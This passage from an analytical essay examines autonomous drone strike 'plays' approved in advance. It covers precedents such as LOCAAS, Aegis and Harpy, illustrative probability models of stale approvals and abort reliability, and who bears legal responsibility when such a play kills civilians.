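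Weapons designers use the term for something much closer to Play B. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, describes weapons that search for a class of target inside a kill box. One of them, LOCAAS, was nearly Play B in a single missile. The Pentagon developed it after the 1991 war to find ballistic missile launchers that hid after firing. It could fly 70 miles, search about 160 square kilometers and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests but never entered service, because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something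 new to attack.

Play B's box is smaller than that, and recognition software has improved greatly since. Even so, LOCAAS is evidence against the claim that armed forces have always accepted this kind of authority. A similar weapon, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, did enter service in the early 1980s. It searched the area where a ship might have moved since launch, but no one ever used it in combat.

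Cruise missiles aimed at fixed targets are a better precedent, at least for Play A. According to Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, they fly great distances and hit targets that a human chain of command has identified, selected and approved. A missile can arrive hours after its target was approved.

Much the same can be true of a bomb dropped from a crewed aircraft. *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post that gives its author's own views, describes an F-16 pilot who flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to bomb a military compound. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and the weather forecast. The pilot then flies into the area from which the bomb can reach the target and presses the release when the computer suggests it. The pilot typically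 never sees the compound, and makes no legal assessment because intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander did that work earlier.

The blog post concludes that control in such a mission is spread across the organization rather than held only by the person who releases the bomb. This is probably the best argument that military practice offers for approving plays, because a play relies on judgment at the same stage. But the argument holds only while the planning staff do their work. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Secretary Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. If that has left fewer people to question a plan, the same play with the same software now involves less human judgment. The comparison is also weaker for mobile targets, because a launcher can drive to a clinic after the play is approved, while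 the compound stays where it is.

Aegis, the air and missile defense system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, is the nearest precedent for Play C. On the captain's authority, the crew can activate "doctrine statements", rules that describe a threat by features such as speed, altitude, heading and distance. Depending on the mode, the system may then fire at any track that fits, without a separate order for each. Like the commander in Play C, the captain decides in advance, and in general terms, what will trigger an attack. The CNAS paper explains that these automatic modes are for raids too large for people to handle. But an Aegis crew is on watch and can quickly take back control. Aegis also defends a ship against things approaching it, while Play C sends drones to look for vehicles that may not be threatening anyone at the time.

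The Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars, needs no crew watching it. Saxon observes that the last human decision is to launch it, which is not a judgment about a target. Its manufacturer told him in 2015 that a person is always involved in acquiring targets and that current systems have no loitering mode, but the company's promotional video describes a weapon that loiters for many hours and attacks radars autonomously. Jensen quotes a writer who thinks the range limits on such munitions could be a model for control without human monitoring.

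The Harpy has an advantage over Play C. It attacks the radar that is transmitting, so the signal that triggers the strike is also fresh evidence that the target is a working military radar. In Play C, the signal triggers attacks on other vehicles and provides no evidence about them. The signal does not show who is nearby in either case.

| Practice | When people give the authority | What they specify | Who can withdraw it |
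|---|---|---|---|
| Kill box in joint doctrine | Before the aircraft arrive | An area; pilots identify each target | The commander, or the pilot by holding fire |
| Cruise missile on a fixed target | Before launch | One place | Often nobody, unless the missile has a link |
| LOCAAS (never fielded) | Before launch | A library of target types and an area | Nobody, without a data link |
| Aegis doctrine statement | Before a raid | Features of an approaching track | The crew on watch |
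| Harpy | Before launch | Transmitting radars in an area | Disputed |

From this history, Work draws the broad conclusion that a weapon meets the standard of appropriate human judgment whenever its choice of target is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, and that live supervision is then optional. His example is a munition that releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own armored vehicle within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators.

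The example supports advance approval that lasts a few seconds and covers a group of vehicles that somebody selected, but it offers little support for Play C. Work himself requires the person who authorizes a weapon to have enough information about the setting, including whether noncombatants are in the engagement area, and nobody can have that information about an inhabited valley for the next 48 hours. The ICRC's account of current practice also supports narrow authority. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time.

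### Timing

The longer the gap between approval and strike, the more likely it is that the approver's information is out of date. Suppose the approver has just confirmed that Play B's box contains no civilian vehicles. Vehicles then enter at random and independently of one another, at an average rate λ of 0.5 an hour. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is P = 1 − e^(−λt).

| Time since approval | λt | Chance of at least one arrival |
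|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.083 | 8% |
| 40 minutes | 0.33 | 28% |
| 48 hours | 24 | Near certainty |

To keep the chance of an arrival below 5%, the approver would have to recheck the box about every six minutes. Location matters as much as time. In a desert where one vehicle passes every 200 hours, the chance of an arrival over 48 hours is about 21%, lower than for 40 minutes in the original box. The directive's required limits on time and area therefore do little to control this risk until someone estimates the traffic.

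The rate is invented, and a real one would vary, since traffic thins out at night and may surge when fighting starts. Families who flee together also do not arrive independently. For the same average number of vehicles, convoys make an arrival less likely but its consequences worse. An arrival leads to casualties only if the vehicle is near a launcher when a drone strikes, or looks like a launcher.

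The model also leaves out departures. If every vehicle crossed the box in 20 minutes, the chance of finding one there at any given moment would level off at about 15%, and ten-hour-old information would be no worse than 40-minute-old information. Old approvals are most dangerous where changes last, such as the arrival of a refugee camp. Passing traffic is still a problem for Play C, which can strike repeatedly. If it struck ten times at well-separated moments, the chance that a civilian vehicle was in the box for at least one strike would be about 81%.

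Quéguiner, drawing on a Human Rights Watch investigation of the 2003 Iraq war, reports that the American process for estimating civilian harm worked rather well for targets planned in advance but much worse for targets that appeared suddenly, because staff had no time to assess them precisely. An early approval given after an hour's work can therefore be better than a later one given in ten seconds, provided somebody checks that the facts still hold when the weapon strikes.

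### Specificity

Play A names six vehicles and Play B names a type. A looser play might authorize the drones to strike anything that commits a hostile act, which in rules of engagement roughly means an attack on one's own forces.

With marked targets, the approver knows the maximum number of strikes and can look at each vehicle. If the approval instead covers a type of target, the results depend on the software's error rate and on what is in the box. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software recognizes 95% of launchers, mistakes 2% of ordinary trucks for launchers, and finds 40 trucks in the box. On average it will strike 0.8 trucks. If the box also holds 20 launchers, it will strike about 19 of them, and about one strike in 25 will be a mistake. If the box holds only two launchers, about three strikes in ten will be mistakes. Even an approver who has read the software's test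 results needs a rough idea of what is in the box to estimate how often its strikes will be mistakes.

Authority to respond to hostile acts does not even specify the kind of target. It might be a launcher, a pickup truck or a person at a window, so the approver has no basis for estimating the harm. The software would also have to interpret conduct, which is harder than matching a shape. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands to surrender with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. Their movements could look similar to a sensor.

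One advantage of a play that lets drones return fire is that the shot fired at them is current evidence of a threat, whereas a launcher that the operator marked 39 minutes ago may since have lost its crew. Soldiers already work under this kind of authority, but they decide on the spot whether a movement is an attack.

### Revocability

An abort button is useful only if the link to the drones works, the operator notices the problem and enough time remains to stop the strike. For example, if these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the abort works 15% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15).

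These figures are also invented, and the steps are unlikely to be independent in combat. Enemy jamming may cut the link while the operator is overloaded with other work. With the same three figures, the chance that all the steps succeed could be as high as 50% if the successes always coincided, or zero if they never did.

Making the radio link perfect would raise the chance that the drones stop only to 25%, because the operator would still have to notice and act in time. Having the drones stop whenever the link fails would instead raise it to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, or 55%. But the enemy could then end the play by jamming the link, and a commander who expects jamming will be tempted to turn the feature off.

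If a weapon does not let its user intervene, the ICRC wants it to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes it, with a backup. The ICRC also holds that the law may sometimes require an attacker with a choice of autonomous weapons to use the one that allows quick intervention. For a play, a working abort may thus be part of choosing a lawful method.

### Whether one strength can make up for another weakness

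The two models can be combined. If the abort works for 15% of arriving vehicles, the chance that it fails for at least one vehicle during a 40-minute play is about 25%. A ten-minute play with no abort carries a risk of 8%. A shorter play can therefore compensate for a weak abort, and in this example it reduces the risk far more than the abort does.

A long play is much harder to offset with a good abort. In 48 hours, 24 vehicles would enter on average, and the operator would need to catch every problem among them. Even an abort that worked 99% of the time would leave about a 21% chance of missing at least one. Play C would need either an almost perfect abort, which is implausible when the approver is asleep, or a box where almost nobody goes.

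Approving a specific target can partly offset a long delay before the strike. The F-16's target compound will still be there in six hours, so an early approval still identifies the right target, but it may no longer reflect conditions on the street outside. A precise choice of target therefore helps with distinction for much longer than with proportionality. Both periods are shorter for a mobile launcher.

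A reliable way to abort a strike also does little to make up for a vague target description. In Play B, even an operator with a perfect link sees a launcher only when a drone finds it, and then has only seconds to do the checking that Play A's operator did using a map. If the operator cannot see what surrounds the launcher, being able to stop the strike is of little use.

Article 57 limits these trade-offs because the duty to cancel an attack adds to the duty to verify targets and does not replace it. A commander who launches Play B without checking the box has broken the rule even if the operator later stops every bad strike. The word "feasible" leaves some flexibility. If jamming makes supervision impossible, the commander does not have to supervise, but must take whatever other precautions remain possible, such as drawing a smaller box, running a shorter play or marking the targets. If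 the commander can still expect excessive civilian harm despite these precautions, Article 57 forbids the attack.

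## Who answers when an approved play kills the wrong people

Suppose Play B destroys a civilian truck and kills its driver. Thirty-one minutes after the approver started the play, a drone matches the truck, which has a folded crane, to the description of a launcher and fires. The approver never saw the truck. A higher commander had ordered the launchers destroyed, and an officer had written the play two years earlier. Testers had measured how often its software makes mistakes, and a company had sold that software to the state now fighting the war.

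All of them contributed to the driver's death, but that doesn't make any of them a criminal. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causation, a matter of fact, from attribution, a judgment about who should bear legal responsibility. Criminal attribution requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a misread sensor image is none of these.

### Duties bind people

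The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes the position that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and not on weapons. On this view, the law requires the person using Play B's drones to hold back wherever he or she can expect unlawful results, but it doesn't require the drones to work out whether a truck is a lawful target. The Manual adds that a person may have to take more precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or building in a shutoff timer, when the weapon's autonomous functions are more sophisticated.

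The 2023 revision refers to "Persons who plan, authorize or make other decisions in conducting attacks". The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* welcomes this wording because it spells out who has the duties. The wording clearly covers the approver and the higher commander. It is less certain whether it covers the person who wrote the play, who made decisions about attacks in general two years before this one.

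In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States took the same position, quoting its earlier argument that the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates uses of weapons. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and would have states ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command.

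All this identifies who has the duties, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke one. The driver can die even if everyone did what the law required.

### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

A war crime is a serious violation of the law of war that a person commits "willfully", which Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, takes to mean intentionally or recklessly. She quotes the Red Cross commentary on the Additional Protocols, which describes a reckless person as one who isn't certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary negligence isn't enough, but the commentary adds that failing to seek precise information is culpable negligence that deserves at least disciplinary punishment. An approver who clicked without looking at the map would be negligent in this way.

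The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets a higher bar for conviction. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase as virtual certainty, so taking a known risk is usually not enough. A mistake of fact is a defense whenever it removes the required state of mind, even if the mistake was foolish. The United States hasn't joined the court, but the court can still try Americans in some cases, such as for crimes on a member state's territory.

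US military law punishes lesser degrees of fault. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, manslaughter includes killing by culpable negligence, and a court-martial can also try a person for negligent homicide, which requires only that the person took less care than a reasonably careful person would have. Crootof cites *United States v. Kick* (1979), in which a military court said the armed forces have a special need to punish deaths from simple negligence because careless acts there are so dangerous. An honest mistake is a defense to a negligence charge only if it was also reasonable.

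The table gives the probable result for different approvers of Play B, assuming that a prosecutor can prove what each of them knew.

| The approver | International Criminal Court | US court-martial |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted civilian trucks destroyed | War crime | Murder |
| Knew that crane trucks were in the box and that the software would strike them | Probably a war crime | Murder or manslaughter |
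| Knew the software confuses the two, suspected crane trucks were there, and didn't check | Probably no crime | Manslaughter |
| Never opened the note about crane trucks | No crime | Negligent homicide or dereliction of duty |
| Read the note and checked the box, but the truck drove in later | No crime | No crime |

The lower rows seldom lead to a trial when the death results from a targeting error in combat. In October 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators found violations of the law of war but no war crime, because the personnel involved had not known they were striking a hospital.

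A mistaken but reasonable approval is normally no crime because the law of war judges attackers on the information they had. But an approver who has read the test results for a play already knows that some of its strikes will probably be mistakes. With the invented figures used earlier (40 ordinary trucks in the box, 2% of which the software mistakes for launchers), the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, which is a substantial risk but not a virtual certainty. With 200 trucks, it would be about 98%.

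Repeating the play has a similar effect. If a commander orders six runs under the original conditions, the chance that at least one truck will be hit is about 99%, although no single approver faces more than a 55% chance. These figures assume that the software's errors are independent, which is doubtful if it repeatedly misidentifies one local model of truck.

Even near certainty that the play would hit civilian trucks wouldn't necessarily make the commander a war criminal. The commander isn't aiming at the trucks, and the closest offense in the Rome Statute requires knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who expects to destroy about one civilian truck for every 19 launchers probably doesn't have that knowledge. The case for prosecution is stronger if there are only two launchers in the box.

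### The author, the testers and the maker

Crootof argues that programmers, designers and manufacturers are directly liable only if they willfully contributed to the crime. An author who wrote Play B to hit civilian trucks would be guilty, but one who described launchers badly almost certainly wouldn't be. The second author may also have written the play in peacetime, and a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict.

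A warning shifts responsibility to the people who receive it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that manufacturers who disclose that a machine may attack the wrong targets can no longer be held responsible for such attacks, because the people who send it into battle anyway have assumed the risk. This gives testers a reason to write warnings, including long ones that nobody reads. If the note on crane trucks is on page 140, it does much more to protect the tester from blame than to protect the driver from attack, and an approver who had ten minutes to prepare could fairly object to being held responsible.

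Testers and lawyers have a separate duty. Cook (2019) writes in *Taming Killer Robots* that international law requires a state to review whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol that contains this rule, but Cook notes that many lawyers consider it binding on every state. Because the duty falls on the state, a careless reviewer is more likely to be reprimanded than imprisoned. Crootof discusses a stricter proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Corn, which would make procurement officials criminally responsible for objectively foreseeable failures of the review process. Under that rule, officials who fielded Play B without testing it on crane trucks might face more legal risk than the approver.

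The company is hard to hold legally responsible. The International Criminal Court tries only people, not companies, and under the Rome Statute an employee who helps with a crime is guilty only if the employee's purpose was to help it. In American civil courts, contractors have a defense if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. A statute bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons. The company's engineers may have more duties if they travel with the unit, because the Pentagon's policy extends law-of-war obligations to contractors who accompany US forces, according to the American Society of International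 Law.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control, even if they neither committed nor ordered the crimes. The best-known early case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines while his troops massacred civilians. A US military commission sentenced him to death, although American attacks had disrupted his communications and no direct evidence linked him to the killings. In 1946 the Supreme Court refused to intervene, holding that commanders must take the measures within their power to control their troops.

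Crootof reads the case as imposing strict liability, a standard that later tribunals have rejected. Under that standard, the approver of Play B would be guilty of whatever the drones did. The modern doctrine has four elements, and how well each fits depends on whether the subordinate is the approver or a drone.

Command responsibility requires a superior and a subordinate who commits a crime. The higher commander and the approver can fill these roles. If the approver ran Play B expecting it to kill truck drivers, and the commander knew and did nothing, the commander could be guilty too. If the approver made a reasonable mistake, there was no crime to prevent or punish. A drone can't be the subordinate because it has no intent and so commits no crime. Crootof reports that Marco Sassòli, a law professor, considers a commander's responsibility for an autonomous weapon closer to direct responsibility.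 That describes a play better, since the approver uses the drones much as a gunner uses a gun.

Formal rank isn't enough to establish effective control, because the superior must actually be able to prevent and punish crimes. Nobody can punish a drone, and an approver can prevent a strike only by noticing the problem and aborting in time. Taken literally, this element gives the approver a better defense when the radio link is worse. Critics whom Crootof cites conclude that commanders could authorize force without taking responsibility for it. Assessing control at the earlier moment when the approver decided whether to start Play B avoids some of this problem, because the approver had complete control over that decision.

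The Rome Statute holds military commanders liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known of them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a higher bar, requiring that a commander at least have had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. American practice has been even more lenient toward commanders. At the court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the 1968 My Lai massacre, the judge told the jury that Medina must have actually known of the killings, and the jury acquitted him. Crootof argues that a weapon's general capacity to behave unpredictably can't count as notice, because human soldiers can also behave unpredictably and their commanders would then always be on notice.

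In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, for failing to prevent or punish murder, rape and looting by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander must take all necessary and reasonable measures but not every conceivable one, and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country. This reasoning would be less helpful to a commander who kept using Play B, because taking a play off a menu is much easier than investigating soldiers abroad.

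### Stopping after the first bad strike

Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's unlawful act would give commanders notice about that robot only or about every robot with the same programming. This is easier to answer for plays, because a play has a name and a version number and runs the same software on every drone. If version 7 of Play B destroyed a crane truck on Monday, an officer who has heard about it and approves version 7 on Tuesday has notice. So does anyone who approves Play C, which launches the same attack. The notice also extends to Play A if its drones search by shape after losing a marked launcher.

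The lower the error rate the testers reported to the approver, the more a wrong strike should alarm them. If the testers reported that the software mistakes 2% of trucks for launchers, one wrong strike among 40 trucks is unsurprising. If they reported 0.02%, the chance of a wrong strike among those 40 was under 1%, so the strike is strong evidence that the tests missed something. But a busy staff may react the other way and dismiss the strike as a fluke because the play's record had been so good.

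A written duty to stop would require the force to suspend a play everywhere after a credible report of a wrong strike, until a named officer had reviewed the cause and lifted the suspension. The Defense Department's AI principles, reprinted in Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, come close. They require engineers to build in the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behavior, but they don't require anyone to use it by a certain time.

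A duty to suspend a play after it kills the wrong people would fill a gap in command responsibility. A prosecutor would have to show only that a particular officer learned of the strike and left the play running, not that the drones committed a crime. An officer who approved a suspended play could hardly claim a reasonable mistake.

Switching off a play after its first bad strike would not protect the people hit in that strike. An enemy could also park decoys beside civilian trucks to provoke a bad strike and get the play switched off. Units that fear losing a useful play would have a reason not to examine the wreckage closely.

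### Sparrow's responsibility gap

If the approver acted reasonably, the play's author wrote honestly and the testers gave proper warning, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for the driver's death, which is called a responsibility gap. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argues that weapons which typically produce such gaps are unethical. He holds that someone must be answerable for each death in a just war, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin".

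His example is an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It makes no error and has reasons of its own, perhaps the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers aren't to blame unless they were negligent, because a system that learns can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
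- The commanding officer looks like someone who fires long-range artillery and accepts that shells may land off target. But an artillery shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a machine really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
- Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that moves people as human suffering does.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

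The drones in Play B apply a description that a person selected, with a known error rate, and unlike the aircraft in Sparrow's example, they have no goals of their own. The artillery comparison therefore mostly holds, and the approver answers for accepting the risk. Sparrow conceded in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still analogous to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A planner that learned from each mission and rewrote its own plays would be closer to his aircraft.

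He also allows for occasional accidents. His condition rules out means of war for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and an accident with a single truck doesn't put Play B in that category. But part of his worry applies even to Play A. He describes a fighter pilot who decides to fire based on icons a computer has drawn and labeled, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the labels are wrong. An operator who marks six launchers because a program labeled them as launchers is in the same position.

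#### Accepting the risk in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to be. That person would write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

Under this proposal, someone would sign for a play and accept the blame for it in advance. That addresses Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since it is less unfair to blame someone who agreed to it. It also suggests that the general who put Play C in the library should sign, not the lieutenant on duty, who can't easily refuse. But a criminal court convicts people for what they did and knew, and a promise to take the blame proves neither. The signature could justify dismissing the general or ending their career. It would mean more if the signer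 knew the play's error rates, which is the understanding the tracing condition calls for.

#### Lowering the standard of fault

Another way to close the gap is to convict people for negligence. Crootof rewrites command responsibility so that a person would be liable for failing to take reasonable measures against an autonomous weapon that they controlled and had reason to know was prone to violations. She thinks this would damage international criminal law. Accidents are so common in war that she expects nearly every commander would become a war criminal, prosecutors would pick cases for political reasons, and a rule written for autonomous weapons would soon spread to all other weapons.

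Crootof probably overstates the danger of punishing negligence. She notes in her own footnotes that American military law already punishes negligent killing, and that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecution of war crimes committed negligently. These laws have not led to the conviction of every commander. But national systems can choose a lighter charge for a less serious fault. If an international court could only convict someone as a war criminal, that label would be far too harsh for an approver who skipped a page of the manual. Crootof mentions Jens Ohlin's proposal to grade the offenses so that reckless attackers face a lesser charge than deliberate ones.

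Even lighter penalties, such as a reprimand or the loss of a command, would suit much of the fault in a bad approval. Dickinson (2018) says in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the importance of administrative accountability is overlooked. The US military handled the Kunduz hospital strike this way.

### The state and "war torts"

The state is the easiest responsible party to identify, because its armed forces fired and their acts count as its own, whoever was at the screen. If the strike breached international law, the state owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or admitting the breach and apologizing. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* notes that domestic law can't excuse a breach of international law, so the state couldn't defend the strike by showing that Play B passed the Pentagon's review.

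States often pay compensation without admitting fault. In July 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes labeled an Iranian airliner as a fighter. The system was in a semi-autonomous mode, so it needed human approval to fire. Other data suggested that the plane was no threat, but the crew authorized the shot and killed all 290 people on board. Crootof recounts that Iran sued and that the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million, but never admitted fault or publicly punished anyone.

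Crootof proposes building on this willingness to pay. She would recognize "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state must pay whether or not any person is guilty of a crime. For autonomous weapons she wants strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Her reasons come from accident law. Proving who was careless is nearly impossible when the cause lies in millions of lines of code. A state liable only for negligence could also run Play B as often as it liked, so long as it took reasonable care each time. Having to pay for every wrong strike would give it a reason to use the play less.

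The proposal may not cover a strike that follows a reasonable mistake, because a war tort as defined in 2016 must still be a violation, and such a strike may not be one. The truck driver's family would then get nothing unless the state chose to pay them. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) points out that no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, however many people it kills. This wider problem matters more to the driver's family than the dispute over machines, since a human pilot's reasonable mistake would leave them in the same position.

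Strict liability limited to autonomous weapons would also encourage states to have an operator click "accept" on a list of targets that software had drawn up, because a state would pay automatically for errors in Play B but not in Play A. The rule would work better if it covered every wrong strike by a drone team, whether a person or software selected the target.

Human Rights Watch demands personal accountability on grounds of deterrence, retribution and the duty to prosecute grave breaches, and even a generous payment doesn't meet that demand. Crootof replies that war torts would add to criminal law without replacing it. If an approver knowingly sent Play B into a crowded market, the state would owe money and the approver would still face trial.

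### The approver as a "moral crumple zone"

Sparrow fears that nobody will be blamed, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, fears that the wrong person will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

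Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they wrongly inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Filters that clogged that night had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. News coverage still blamed human error. The presidential commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

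Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) makes the same point about airliners, where software does most of the flying while regulations hold the pilots responsible.

The approval of Play B carries one name and one time, so it is the easiest fact for an investigator or a reporter to find. But several offices, over a period of years, chose the training images, wrote "launcher" as a description and left crane trucks out of the tests. If the screen never showed the operator a picture of the truck, blaming the operator for not recognizing it repeats the error of blaming the operators at Three Mile Island.

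This doesn't always happen. Nobody on the Vincennes was publicly punished, although its crew had better evidence than Play B's approver would have. Armed forces sometimes protect the person at the console, particularly when a trial would expose senior officers or a valued weapon. The two worries are compatible, because a criminal court could acquit the approver for lack of intent while the service ended the same officer's career and left the play unchanged.

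### How exposure differs between the plays

In Play A the approver is answerable mainly for picking the wrong vehicle. If the crane truck was one of the six that the operator marked, the operator made the mistake minutes earlier, from an image that investigators can review to judge whether the choice was reasonable. If the drones lost a marked launcher and hit the truck instead, investigators would look at the software and at whether the approver knew it could make that error.

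Play B's approver chose no specific vehicle, so an inquiry would have to ask what risk he or she accepted, including whether the approver knew the error rate and roughly how much traffic to expect. Fault of this kind is harder to prove than a bad identification. The play's author and testers are also more exposed than in Play A, because the description determined which vehicles were targeted.

With Play C, the approver can truthfully say that nobody could have known a truck would enter 40 hours later. A prosecutor would answer that approving two days of strikes in an inhabited valley meant accepting that risk. The long window therefore makes it harder to prove that the approver knew about the truck, but it strengthens the case for recklessness in courts that punish it. The same approval would be reasonable on an empty test range.

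Play C also lasts longer than one shift, so someone other than the approver may be responsible for it on the second night. If a colleague takes over monitoring when the approver goes off duty, sees families arriving and does nothing, that colleague may be guiltier than the person who signed. If nobody takes over, nobody in the unit could have known that families were arriving, and the higher commander who allowed this is the person to question.

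The power to abort therefore increases exposure to prosecution. It gives someone a later chance to learn of the danger and fail to act, and a person who silently watches a drone close in on a clinic can't plead ignorance. An officer worried mainly about prosecution might prefer a play that nobody can stop or watch. The Manual partly counters that reasoning by treating monitoring as a possible precaution, because an officer who could feasibly have watched and chose not to also has a failure to explain.

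### What an inquiry would need

Whether anyone answers for the truck depends largely on what the force recorded. The same problem affects the Pentagon's inquiry into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The directive's call for auditable technology is a start, but an investigator of Play B would need at least the following.

| Record | What it could establish | Whom it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
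| The exact version of the play, with every change and who made it | Whether the description included crane trucks | Author, maker |
| Test results, and the summary that the approver received | Whether anyone knew of the confusion and passed it on | Testers, approver |
| What was on the screen at approval, and for how long | What the approver could have seen | Approver, designers |
| Reconnaissance of the box, with times | Whether the approver could have expected trucks | Approver, intelligence staff |
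| The drone's image of the truck and its confidence score | Whether a person would have made the same mistake | Maker, testers |
| State of the radio link, warnings and abort commands | Whether anyone could have stopped the strike | Operator on watch |
| Orders, and reports of earlier bad strikes | Who had notice and kept using the play | Higher commander |

The drone's image is the record most likely to be missing, because jamming may stop the drone from sending it and the explosion may destroy the original. A designer can reduce this risk by having each drone send a single frame before it fires, or store one on another drone in the team.

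Since no log can prove that the approver read the note on crane trucks, an investigator would also have to interview the approver, preferably before anyone can prepare or coach the answer. The victims' families are in a weaker position than the investigator because the force that fired owns all of these records. Human Rights Watch complains that prosecuting a commander for a subordinate's crimes often requires internal military evidence and the state's cooperation. Crootof replies that this is true of all foreign and international prosecutions based on superior responsibility, whatever the weapon.

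## Experiments on whether people judge machine plans or merely approve them

A log can show who approved Play B and when, but not whether that person would have refused a flawed version of it. Experimenters can test this by giving people bad advice or plans and counting how many they accept. No published experiment appears to have tested a whole strike play this way. The closest ones test advice about single targets, moral choices by military cadets, and permissions for AI assistants that handle email and shopping.

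### The rubber-stamp argument and the reply

The claim that approval is a rubber stamp rests on four premises:

1. The approver decides from a summary that the planning software produced, so a mistake in the software is also a mistake in the summary.
2. Plans arrive faster than anyone can check them.
3. Refusals are rare, and they cost the person who refuses time and perhaps a superior's goodwill.
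4. Armed forces then treat the approval as proof that a human judged the strike.

If all four are true, approval puts a person's name on the software's decision without improving it. The premise about speed gets the most attention. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised it at a Washington hearing in September. The premise about summaries may matter more for plays. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a person who approves an AI agent's high-level plan can't catch an error in its details. For example, an approver who reads "destroy launchers in this box" can't tell from those words that the software mistakes crane trucks for launchers.

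Defenders of plays reply that operators approve each shot under the worst pressure, while a commander can approve a play before the fight, with time, staff and a lawyer. Suppose Play B's drones find 20 launchers in 40 minutes. If a proper check takes three minutes, one operator can check only 13 of them in that time. The same operator could have spent an hour checking the box before take-off. Experience with civilian AI agents supports part of this reply. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approval of each action is already showing strain, and Microsoft has argued that software should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

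The reply answers the premise about speed well. It also helps with the summary problem, but only if the staff use the extra hour to look at evidence that the planning software didn't produce, such as separate reconnaissance images. It doesn't make refusing any easier, and refusing may become harder once a whole staff has spent an hour on a plan.

#### Why the approval rate proves little

Critics often cite how rarely approvers refuse, but this is weak evidence that they aren't judging the plans, because most plans may be sound. Suppose 5% of plays have a serious flaw. An officer who approves 99% of plays without reading them lets through almost all the flawed ones. An officer who approves every sound play and only 20% of the flawed ones approves 96% overall. Their approval rates are similar, but about 5% of the plays the first officer approves are flawed, compared with about 1% for the second.

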